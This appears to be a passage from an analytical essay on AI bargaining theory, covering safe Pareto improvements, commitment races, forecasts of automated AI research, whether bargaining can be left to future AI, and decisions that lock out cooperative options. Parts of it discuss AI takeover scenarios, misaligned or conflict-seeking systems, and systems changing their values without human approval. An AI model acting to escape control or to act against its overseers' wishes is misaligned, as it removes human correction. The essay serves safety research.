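These cases suggest that a company with a deadline could put even incomplete bargaining theory to use within a year or two. But they are famous because they succeeded, and many economic theories never reach practice. In both cases, the buyer had already decided to run a match or an auction and needed to know how. No AI company has an obvious equivalent reason to ask for an SPI. The economists could also correct their mistakes in later matches and auctions, while two AI systems that make irrevocable, incompatible commitments might not get another chance.

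### Forecasts of automated research

Most published forecasts of AI progress are about automated software work or AI research. They are therefore more informative about when AI systems could supply trustworthy bargaining theory (m in the model) than about when the binding decision will be made (d).

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the post on commitment races. Several of its forecasts concern an "automated coder", AI that a company developing advanced AI would value so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median date for this at mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's at mid-2030.

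In August, the AI Futures Project published a simpler way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making software engineers at these companies twice as fast. He also guessed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, was doubling every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mark the automated coder's arrival. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. Nobody can measure the growth rate well, and if the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would move to early 2030.

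On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported their estimate that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

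Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

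Five days after the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought these updates went in the right direction but perhaps too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

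The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of having, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

| Who | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
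| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
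| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |

The November forecast deserves some caution. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. Their methods also give different dates for a superhuman AI researcher. One version of their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report in November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to take faster progress seriously, but also to expect more large revisions, possibly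 in the other direction.

The forecasts since August also leave out deliberate slowdowns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If either happened, these milestones would come later than the dates in the table.

None of these milestones guarantees trustworthy AI-made bargaining theory. Software engineers can run a program, and AI researchers can train a model and measure its performance, but neither check would show whether an argument about SPIs uses the right assumptions. DiGiovanni found that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive before anyone has good reason to trust its bargaining theory. Top-expert-dominating AI should be able to produce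 trustworthy theory, since its definition covers virtually all tasks, but people would still have to decide whether to rely on it.

### When binding decisions may fall

It is much harder to find forecasts of when an AI system will be able to bind a company or a government to a demand. None of the milestones in the table covers this. A government might refuse to give a system that power for years after the technology allows it, while a company might hand routine negotiations to a fairly weak system early because it is cheap.

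Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how events turn out. The point of no return bears more directly on when developers make their last useful choices about AI bargaining. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass it during 2027, but considers this a realistic possibility.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also thinks people could lose control soon. In a series of lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He was speaking for himself, not the foundation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes warnings of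 such a disaster within months as outliers. According to the magazine, the consensus even among people who worry about AI takeover is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

A takeover need not involve two AI systems bargaining, so these warnings don't indicate when the kind of conflict that SPIs address would occur. They do suggest when developers might lose their influence over such a conflict. After that, developers could no longer act to preserve SPIs, though a published theory might still affect the AI systems' later decisions if the systems took it into account.

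That opportunity might end even sooner for surrogate goals. DiGiovanni notes that they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Those commitments could come years before the dangerous negotiation.

### Whether the theory will come too late

Bargaining theory could still come too late even if much of the past decade's delay was avoidable. Suppose that a well-staffed team starting in November 2026 needed two years to relax the main assumptions, six months to write advice for developers and another year to get it tested and adopted. The advice would then be ready for use in spring 2030. Suppose also that the binding decision came within two years of top-expert-dominating AI. If that AI arrived before 2028, the decision would come before 2030, too early for the theory to inform it. On the November forecast, the chance of missing the decision would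 be at least 35–65%, not counting cases in which the AI arrives in 2028.

Hiring more people would not necessarily make such a schedule achievable. New researchers would need time to learn a subject that few people can teach, and some of the remaining questions depend on the answers to others. Developers would be making their decisions during the fastest period of AI progress so far, while dealing with many other urgent problems. They would have little reason to trust a complicated new theory that almost nobody outside a small field had examined.

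This is a strong argument against relying on a finished theory if transformative AI arrives in the next two or three years. It is much weaker against simple advice, such as the earlier warning about commitments that would rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni proposes a short checklist of risk factors that people and AI systems could consult, and simple measures such as putting good material about SPIs into training data. Neither requires a proof that every agent would choose to take part in an SPI.

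This could make the time needed far shorter. If researchers took three months to write such advice, three to test it and three to persuade a company, it would be usable by August 2027. These numbers are illustrative, but nine months isn't absurd, since the government designed and held its first spectrum auction in under a year. In the scenario where the full theory arrives in spring 2030, the advice would be ready more than two and a half years earlier. That would still be too late if an AI system made an irrevocable commitment in early 2027.

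Simple advice can also be wrong, and some of the unsettled theory affects which advice is right. For example, DiGiovanni raises the possibility that SPIs are harder to arrange when one side moves first, so a developer who followed the advice "don't commit yet" and ended up moving second might lose the option of an SPI. DiGiovanni also allows that a checklist might miss most of the danger if the danger comes mainly from the general pressure to commit early. Researchers would therefore have to resolve at least the questions that could reverse the advice before giving it to developers, and the nine-month estimate depends on their being able to do this quickly.

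## The argument for leaving the problem to future AI systems

The deferral argument is that people should leave bargaining problems to more capable future AI systems and spend their time on something else. An AI system that can bargain on behalf of a government may also be able to work out how to bargain well. If so, it would matter little that human theory takes years to reach practice.

In 2023, a reader of DiGiovanni's post on confusions about game theory asked on the forum LessWrong why most of the problems in it couldn't "just be left to the AIs". The reader saw them as technical problems that AI systems should in theory be good at solving, and added that future superintelligences would have a strong motive to solve them and would know the strategic situation they were actually in. A participant in another online discussion expected that a superintelligence wouldn't need humans to tell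 it the best bargaining mathematics.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Bargaining problems are technical problems that capable AI systems can solve.
2. AI systems will be able to solve them before they face high-stakes bargaining.
3. They will want solutions that people would endorse.
4. Nothing that anyone does earlier removes those solutions.

If all four are true, the world resembles case 3 of the model, where AI systems supply the theory before the binding decision and human theory adds nothing. The argument may be a little stronger than in the model, because the model's date m allows time for people to check an AI-made result, while an AI system that makes the binding decision itself can use its own result at once.

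DiGiovanni replied that people can safely defer some of these problems, but fewer than the reader thought. He gave six reasons for working on them now and marked the last three as less important or possibly less important. The table adds the premise that each reason mainly bears on, which was not in his list.

| DiGiovanni's reason | Bears on | His ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment races are subtle, and unfamiliar to a general intelligence that hasn't reflected on them | Premises 1 and 2 | More important |
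| People might make bad decisions about commitments and lock early AGIs into them | Premise 4 | More important |
| Knowing the default risk shows how cautiously to deploy even AI systems that try to do what people want | Whether to rely on deferral at all | More important |
| Decision theory may have no right answer on which AGIs will converge | Premises 1 and 3 | Less important |
| People may be able to partly shape an AI system's goals, and should know how much effort that deserves | Premise 3 | Maybe less important, very uncertain |
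| Making cooperative commitments credible may need a head start | Premises 2 and 4 | Maybe less important, very uncertain |

### What AI systems would have in their favour

AI systems may be much better than people at the things that usually prevent wars. Suppose countries A and B agree that A has an 80% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots, with an 80% chance for A. But if nothing binds A to the result, A will attack if it loses the draw. B then survives only by winning both the draw and the war, so its chance falls from 20% to 4% and it has good reason to refuse. Two AI systems that could bind themselves to the result would not have this problem. They might also avoid disputes over the odds by letting each other inspect their code or their forces.

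Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accepted much of this in 2022. They thought that AGIs could avoid some kinds of conflict if they were good enough at making credible commitments and disclosing private information. But they warned that adopting the necessary technology might be risky while several AI projects are competing, and that some commitments and disclosures may be computationally very hard to make credible. These abilities also wouldn't settle a game like Chicken, or stop agents that want conflict for its own sake. It is also unclear whether bluffs become easier to detect as AIs grow more intelligent, because the bluffers improve too.

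People who work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) also support part of the deferral argument. In DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda, CLR agrees that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without its help. DiGiovanni adds only that this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because AI systems or people might close off the option by mistake, and general progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He thinks making SPIs even more likely is worthwhile because the conflicts could be so destructive.

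This is a big concession. In the earlier example, a simulated war was worth 12 units to each side. If the two systems had a 95% chance of arriving at it unaided, even a perfect and timely human result would add at most 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 units. At 60%, it could add up to 4.8 units. The case for CLR's work therefore depends on this probability, which CLR doesn't state, and on how much a real conflict would destroy. If AI systems will probably use SPIs anyway, human researchers do the most good by preventing mistakes that would stop them from doing so.

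### Whether capable systems can solve bargaining

How well a bargaining method works depends on who the other side is, whereas engineers can compare bridge designs without considering who else is building bridges. An AI system that has mostly met agents that back down will learn to hold firm, while one that has mostly met stubborn agents may learn to compromise. DiGiovanni points out that highly capable systems could therefore end up with different methods, each of which worked well against the agents that system had met. Agreeing on a decision theory (a general account of how to choose rationally) wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because two systems with the same theory may still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other.

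Torges (2021) goes further in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, arguing that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been certain of resolving the Cuban missile crisis. They might have preferred different bargains, like the drivers in Chicken, or started with different beliefs about each other, so that one took the other's serious threat for a bluff. He thinks greater bargaining skill does little to solve either problem.

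People show something similar in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites a comparison in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone who grew up where 25% is normal could easily offend a person from a place where the usual offer is twice that. Most studies of games between people from different cultures find less cooperation, but Torges calls this weak evidence because ordinary distrust of strangers could explain it.

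More capable systems might try to solve the problem by agreeing on a rule for choosing between bargains. But each rule favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He allows that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to discuss which principles of fairness both sides could accept, and then follow them, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

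Premise 1 therefore combines a claim about solving the mathematics with a claim about choosing between efficient bargains. Arbitrarily capable systems should be able to solve the mathematics, such as working out which SPIs exist in a given game and when each agent would choose to take part, though early systems might make mistakes. But choosing between several efficient bargains isn't a purely mathematical problem, and two systems could fail at it however capable they are.

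Torges's argument doesn't show that human theory would help, because if no bargain is uniquely correct, human researchers won't find one either. It does support work on methods that don't require agreement about fairness, such as SPIs, and efforts to get developers to agree on something before their systems meet. It gives much less support to searching for a better formula for fair division, which DiGiovanni himself isn't especially excited about.

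### Whether they can solve it in time

If AI systems were arbitrarily capable from the start, premise 2 would be easy to defend for the mathematical part of the problem, because a system could work out all the theory it needed before its first negotiation. DiGiovanni's main objection is that an AGI could acquire enough power for high-stakes bargaining without being that capable. It could control weapons or a large company's money while still being mediocre at bargaining theory. Commitment races make this problem worse by leaving the system little time to think.

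Skill at designing chips or avoiding a Prisoner's Dilemma may not help AI systems much with commitment races, which look quite unlike those problems. DiGiovanni calls it complacent to expect that early AGIs will "definitely" be better at handling these races than people who have specialised in them. This leaves open that early AGIs will probably be better, in which case human work is insurance against the less likely outcome that they are not.

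One reply to the claim about superintelligence in that other discussion was that future AI systems will probably be successors of language models, not ideal reasoners. They may pick up bargaining habits from their training and apply them without reflection. This seems right about how such systems get their habits, but a system that can do research can also examine its habits if it has the time and a reason to. Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on whether someone, or some system, makes time to examine those habits before the first dangerous negotiation.

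Researchers have argued for years about the same question of order in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just good enough to help find better alignment methods. In a comment on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Christiano agreed that this kind of help was extremely important, and a major reason why his own research might not matter in the long term. But he still saw several reasons to do alignment research in advance:

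- AI systems might become dangerous before they are good at alignment, or remain bad at some parts of it.
- People who are good at alignment themselves are more likely to recognise good work by AI systems, and to know how to train them to do it.
- Some research has what Ord calls serial depth, so early work can make larger efforts possible later.
- The problem might have no solution, and people could respond better if they found that out early.

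DiGiovanni cited this comment in his 2023 reply, and all four reasons apply to bargaining. For example, AI systems could become good at making credible threats before they become good at working out how to avoid carrying them out. If some bargaining problems turned out to have no solution, developers would also have a strong reason not to let separate systems negotiate over anything vital.

Christiano also thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly, so for him the possibility of deferral was a reason to divide effort between the two rather than stop direct research.

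Others in the thread disagreed about how much time would pass between AI systems becoming useful for research and becoming dangerous. One expected at least another five to ten years of useful alignment work from systems that were superhuman but not yet deceptive. Another put roughly even odds on AI systems surpassing people at AI research before they surpassed them at alignment research. These were informal guesses about alignment, made in 2022. AI systems could easily become good at bargaining theory later than at alignment, because far fewer people work on it and the systems therefore have fewer examples to learn from.

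### Whether they would want what people want

Premise 3 looks strongest for SPIs. DiGiovanni notes that SPIs leave no party worse off, so even an AI system with goals its developers dislike has no clear reason to sabotage research on them. But a system that expects to get more by threatening people has a reason to reject a fair split.

But even a system that shares its developers' goals could take a risk they would not accept. Suppose an AI system is choosing between demanding 50% and demanding 60% of a resource, and its counterpart was built in a similar way. On one view of rational choice, the system should reason that its counterpart will probably make the same choice it does, so demanding 60% would probably lead to war. On another view, the system can't affect its counterpart's choice, so it should demand 60% if it expects the counterpart to give way. If war resulted, the system might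 still consider its gamble reasonable, while developers who hold the first view would regard it as a terrible mistake.

Greater intelligence might not remove this disagreement. DiGiovanni doubts that decision theory has a single right answer on which AGIs will converge, particularly before the important decisions. In a separate comment, DiGiovanni suggests that if there is no correct way to do philosophy, people have more reason to do such work themselves, because they can't count on AI systems to reach the answer they would have endorsed. But people also disagree about decision theory, so developers have no single human view to build into AI systems.

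His minimal proposal is to instruct AI systems to be cautious about hard problems in decision theory when they may have to act without consulting anyone. This might need very little theory, but developers would still have to know enough about the problems to give the instruction and understand their systems' questions.

In 2022, Clifton and his co-authors connected this premise to alignment research by asking when technical work aimed specifically at AGI conflict could change the outcome. One of their two necessary conditions is that AGIs won't always avoid conflict, even though it destroys resources. This requires either that some AGIs don't regard the conflict as costly, or that AGIs capable enough to get into a costly conflict aren't always capable enough to avoid it. The deferral argument rejects the latter possibility.

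The other condition concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. If intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary to prevent conflicts that the overseers would reject on reflection, separate work on conflict would be redundant. Clifton and his co-authors describe ways it might not be sufficient. An AI system might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave them unable to correct its misunderstanding of what they wanted. Intent alignment might also not be necessary, because changes to the training data could perhaps make a system less spiteful or less risk-seeking even if developers failed to align it in other ways.

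They tentatively favoured advice on bargaining, to stop intent-aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions, and research into how AI systems come to prefer conflict. The deferral argument applies much more easily to the advice, because an aligned system could work it out for itself if it had time. A system that already prefers conflict has no reason to look for ways to remove that preference, so people or earlier AI systems would have to do that research before the system is trained.

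More capability doesn't make premise 3 true. An arbitrarily capable system would know exactly which solution its developers would endorse, but it might still prefer another. An early system could have the same problem, or it could misunderstand what its developers wanted.

### Whether developers are better placed to agree

Torges argues that today's AI developers may find it easier to reach an agreement than their systems would, because the developers can hardly tell who would gain from each rule for dividing things, while the systems will know. The developers can still tell that a war between their systems would be a disaster.

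A version of the earlier example shows why this could matter. Two developers must choose between two rules. One rule gives 60 units to the first developer and 40 to the second, and the other rule does the reverse. If they fail to agree, each gets only 10. A developer who knows which rule favours it gains 20 units by getting its way. A developer who is only 55% sure expects 51 units from the rule it prefers and 49 from the other, so it can gain only 2 units by insisting and would lose about 40 if the talks fail.

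Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains, and don't value very large prizes in proportion to their size. Both tendencies make a safe compromise more attractive, and he expects them to be weaker in AI systems. He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators have good reason to explore together when they don't know which deals are possible, but tend to start manoeuvring for the best one for themselves once they know. Those who explore together may settle for a worse deal than necessary, but are less likely to end up with none.

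Developers could agree on features of training, such as common instructions for the people who rate how their systems behave in negotiations. They could also build a single system together, so that separate systems wouldn't have to bargain. Torges tends to favour a joint system, especially in a close race, but thinks the cost of running a joint project would lead developers to build separate, compatible systems instead.

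He doesn't claim that developers will succeed. In his simple model, agreement is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may be powerful enough not to need an agreement. In a close race, each developer may commit to its choices before seeing what the other has done. Developers who have never heard of the problem are also less likely to solve it.

His argument is a reason to act early, because the useful ignorance won't last. He counts people who rely on AI advice among the better-informed successors, and developers increasingly rely on such advice. But a theory that shows each developer which rule would serve it best could make agreement harder, so bargaining theorists would help more by explaining how separately trained systems can clash and by proposing arrangements that don't obviously favour anyone.

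### How far to rely on deferral

DiGiovanni's third reason is that developers deciding whether to defer to AI systems need to know how likely those systems are to get into conflict even when each follows its own incentives rationally. Developers can let the systems handle bargaining if the risk is tiny, but should be cautious about deploying even well-aligned systems if it is large. AI systems doing research may eventually make the best estimate of this risk, but developers will need at least a rough one before they hand over the decisions.

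People who leave the problem to future AI systems will also need to judge the research those systems produce. One participant in the *A minimal viable product for alignment* thread argued that checking an alignment proposal is no easier than producing one, because far more proposals look good than are good. Another replied that this depends on the field, since checking is much easier than producing in mathematics, and that alignment is probably somewhere between mathematics and fields where everything rests on complicated judgments.

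A third gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it may have taken only about a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good cipher, and nobody has yet proved it secure. If bargaining theory is similar, human researchers could shorten the time before people can trust a theorem from an AI system, even if they never produce a usable one themselves. But this benefit is much smaller if the AI systems make their own bargaining decisions, because they won't wait for anyone's approval.

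The deferral argument is therefore most convincing for questions whose answers people can check, and for AI systems that have plenty of time before they must commit. Even then it depends on premise 4, because a system that finds the right solution can't use it if an earlier decision has ruled it out.

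## Decisions that could close options before AI systems solve the problem

By the time an AI system works out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), its developers or an earlier AI system may have already made the SPI impossible or unattractive. In CLR's 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and divides it into two kinds. In implementation lock-out, a system can't carry out an SPI because of a rule or commitment it can't undo. In incentive lock-out, all the parties could still carry one out, but at least one no longer expects to gain by joining.

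### Rules and commitments that make an SPI impossible

In DiGiovanni's example of implementation lock-out, developers who worry about misaligned AI adopt a sensible-sounding rule that forbids a system to change its values without human approval. Adopting a surrogate goal is a change of values, so it would need approval too. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval, and the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it can't reach any human, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment.

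The exception may be harder to get right than it looks, because the system would have to judge for itself whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether people are out of reach, and an enemy could try to fool it about either. But the ban may also do less damage than the example suggests. DiGiovanni notes that an agent can get the effect of a surrogate goal by changing only how it responds to threats, without broadly changing its preferences. A simulated war doesn't require new values either, so the ban might allow both, depending on its wording.

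A hasty commitment could be worse. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share of those values whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Each system could instead have submitted a program that made the same demand but also proposed that, if the talks failed, both sides would try to take over without using doomsday devices. That outcome would still be bad, but much better for both. If the more aggressive system has irrevocably committed to a program without this fallback, nothing the other system proposes later can help.

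### How expecting an SPI can spoil it

Incentive lock-out can result from moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect to be protected from the consequences. An agent that expects an SPI to make conflict harmless has less reason to keep its demands modest.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. If A demands 50, B accepts 90% of the time. If A demands 60, B accepts 70% of the time. If B refuses, they fight. As in the earlier example, a real war is worth 10 to each side and a simulated war is worth 50. B's acceptance rates are the same for both kinds of war.

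| A's demand | Type of war | Chance of war | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Real | 10% | 46 | 46 |
| 50 | Simulated | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | Real | 30% | 45 | 31 |
| 60 | Simulated | 30% | 57 | 43 |

A does slightly better by demanding 50 if war would be real, but much better by demanding 60 if war would be simulated. B therefore expects to face a demand for 60 if it joins the SPI. It expects 43 from joining and 46 from staying out, so it stays out. Both sides then get 46, although each could have had 50 if A had been able to promise not to raise its demand.

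B therefore needs some assurance about A's demand, which DiGiovanni's two conditions, participation independence and foreknowledge independence, are meant to provide. If A demands 60 when B joins and 50 when B stays out, A violates participation independence, because its demand depends on B's choice. If A satisfies that condition, B always gains by joining, because a simulated war raises B's payoff at either demand, from 46 to 50 or from 31 to 43.

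Suppose instead that A expects B to join and commits to demanding 60 whatever B does. This satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, because A would have demanded 50 if it had known beforehand that B would stay out. B now has a reason to join, since it gets 43 by joining and 31 by staying out. But B would have gotten 46 if A had never heard of simulated wars.

If B stays out anyway, perhaps because it doesn't understand SPIs or can't verify A's promise, the chance of a real war is 30% instead of 10%. DiGiovanni sees preventing this as an advantage of foreknowledge independence, because if preparing for an SPI doesn't change a system's demands, it can't make conflict more likely with systems that refuse to take part. Some SPI researchers consider the condition important, but he admits that the precise argument for requiring it is less clear than the argument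 for participation independence.

In the example, B could commit beforehand to join the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) only if A satisfies foreknowledge independence. A would then do best by demanding 50, and both would get 50. But if A had already fixed its demand at 60, B would lose 12 units by refusing to join, so A might not believe that B would refuse. The two could then enter a commitment race over the terms of the SPI.

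In the 2024 model of renegotiation, participation independence holds automatically. Both sides commit at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice, and adding a renegotiation clause leaves the original demand unchanged. These features don't guarantee foreknowledge independence, because a player who expects to renegotiate might choose a higher original demand.

### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

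Suppose A owns some factories and plans to build a successor that cares slightly more about an otherwise worthless statue than about the factories. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the statue. If A fixes its demands before building the successor, it has little reason to moderate them, because carrying out a threat would destroy only the statue, which A doesn't care about. If A builds the successor first and lets it choose the demands, the successor will be about as cautious as A would have been with its factories at risk.

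This is why DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals are more likely to have to come before all other bargaining commitments if foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary. He also mentions a possible advantage of surrogate goals that would make their timing more important. The 2024 result requires each side to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. With a surrogate goal, it might be enough to verify that the system's goal has changed and that the system now makes the decisions. If other kinds of SPI proved impossible to verify, surrogate goals might be the only kind that could be used.

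It isn't clear which decisions count as bargaining commitments for this purpose. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about a person who will instruct an AI system to manage their resources in twenty years. Because they know they will use surrogate goals later, they might make many decisions differently before then, including decisions about how to train AI systems. A company that expects surrogate goals to make threats harmless might likewise train its models to bargain hard, which would raise its demands without a formal commitment. DiGiovanni wants to find out which decisions developers must leave to successors that already have surrogate goals.

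### Attitudes to decision theory

Early choices could also affect SPIs more gradually, by shaping what AI systems believe about rational choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains why even an AI system capable of improving itself might not notice and replace a bad decision theory.

The paper's main example is causal decision theory, under which an agent takes the action with the best effects and treats anything it can't influence as fixed. Suppose an agent that follows this theory is about to be copied, and the copies will play the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. If the agent changes how it makes decisions before the copying, both copies inherit the change, so the theory recommends becoming an agent that cooperates with its copy. After the copying, a change to one copy no longer affects the other, so the theory recommends defecting.

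Causal decision theory can recommend its own replacement, but the replacement keeps part of the problem. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the new agent would permanently judge its actions by what it could have influenced at the moment it changed. It would cooperate with copies made after that moment, but could still defect against a nearly identical system that split off earlier. The agent's behavior years later would then depend on when it first had the chance to modify itself.

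DiGiovanni writes more generally, citing Cooper and colleagues, that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". He asks how future AI systems' incentives to use SPIs might depend on the attitudes of earlier systems and people, even if nobody has locked those attitudes in. Such attitudes could plausibly matter, though it is unclear how much, because they affect how much an agent demands from a similar counterpart, as in the earlier choice between demanding 50% and 60%. DiGiovanni places his question about incentives among those that seem less tractable or less urgent than the two kinds of lock-out.

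Current models' answers to Newcomb's problem give some evidence of their attitudes to decision theory. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a small, certain prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the prediction has already happened. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that the major models of early 2026 take only the closed box. It also describes a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which found that more capable models were more likely to do so.

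That correlation may exist because newer models learned from more text by people who favour taking only the closed box, rather than because attitudes improve as models become more capable. A model's answer to a famous puzzle also may not predict how it would bargain. The correlation leaves open what would happen to a capable system whose training had pushed it firmly towards causal decision theory.

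### The time needed to make cooperation credible

A simple demand is probably easier to make credible than a cooperative policy with many conditions. If A wants to adopt such a policy but can't yet prove to B that it will follow it, B could meanwhile lock in a high demand, hoping that A will give way. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that A might avoid learning about B's commitments until it can make its own, so that B gains nothing by going first. He warns that this is risky because B might do the same, and both could then commit without knowing what the other had done.

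Having the tools ready earlier would be safer. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which people use to examine a model's internals, as a possible way to verify commitments. Developers could also build software that keeps a system's basic demands separate from its instructions for renegotiation. A system that can't yet commit to a complete policy could commit to part of one, for example by handing later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal. Its developers could put strong norms of impartial bargaining in a specification that others can audit.

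An SPI might also work if others only partly believe in it. DiGiovanni describes an agent that takes threats against its surrogate goal more seriously than it needs to. For example, the agent might give in as often to a surrogate threat that would leave the threatener 10 units worse off if carried out as to a threat against the original goal that would leave the threatener 12 units worse off. The difference compensates the threatener for the risk that the agent won't respond to surrogate threats. But it also makes threatening the agent somewhat more attractive, so better verification would still be valuable.

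This argument for starting early depends on how slowly trust develops. If AI systems could build and check the necessary tools within days, a head start of several years would add little. DiGiovanni's 2026 model doesn't include an estimate of the delay.

### Who would need to know what, and when

These mistakes differ in who would have to act to avoid them and how much theory that would take. DiGiovanni's agenda has no schedule, so the timing and the amounts of theory in the table are rough judgments based on how each mistake would happen.

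| Route to lock-out | Who decides | Roughly when | Theory needed to avoid the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or commitment makes an SPI impossible | Staff who write rules for AI systems, and later the systems themselves | From now on for rules; from the first binding negotiations for commitments | Awareness of SPIs and a short checklist |
| Expecting an SPI raises demands | Developers and AI systems that set bargaining policies | Before the first serious bargaining commitment, and possibly during earlier training | Awareness that order may matter; more theory to say which order is right |
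| Training entrenches an attitude to decision theory | Developers who choose training data and methods, and AI systems that help train their successors | At each major training run | Awareness to avoid doing it by accident; much more conceptual research to choose a good attitude |
| Cooperative commitments become credible too late | Developers and researchers who build verification tools | Before rivals can lock in demands | A clear account of what others must be able to verify, followed mostly by engineering |

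Developers might use a checklist to consider whether a rule still makes sense when a system can't consult anyone, and whether a commitment leaves room to renegotiate. They could answer both questions without understanding any proofs. But they can't yet use a checklist to decide whether to adopt surrogate goals before training a model to negotiate, because researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Settling that would require further theory, though perhaps not a complete theorem about how agents choose SPIs.

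Decisions that close options can come well before the dangerous negotiation. Developers already write rules about when AI systems may change their values or act without approval, and they could write a harmful one long before any system has the authority to bargain for a government. In the model with d, h and m, the binding decision is then the last point at which anyone can change that rule. AI systems could therefore produce a theory in time for the negotiation but too late to change the rule.

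### Evidence and objections

Nobody has observed SPI lock-out in a real high-stakes negotiation between AI systems, so the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can only look for early signs of it, such as models that recommend rash commitments. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says it has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), a guide to further tests, describes a starting workflow and gives a rough sense of which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad.

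Such tests can show that a model makes a certain mistake, but not how often the mistake would lead to lock-out. The frequency also depends on whether anyone gives the model authority to commit, whether its developers notice the problem, and whether the commitment is irrevocable. DiGiovanni gives no probability for lock-out and argues instead that the stakes are high enough to make even a small improvement worthwhile.

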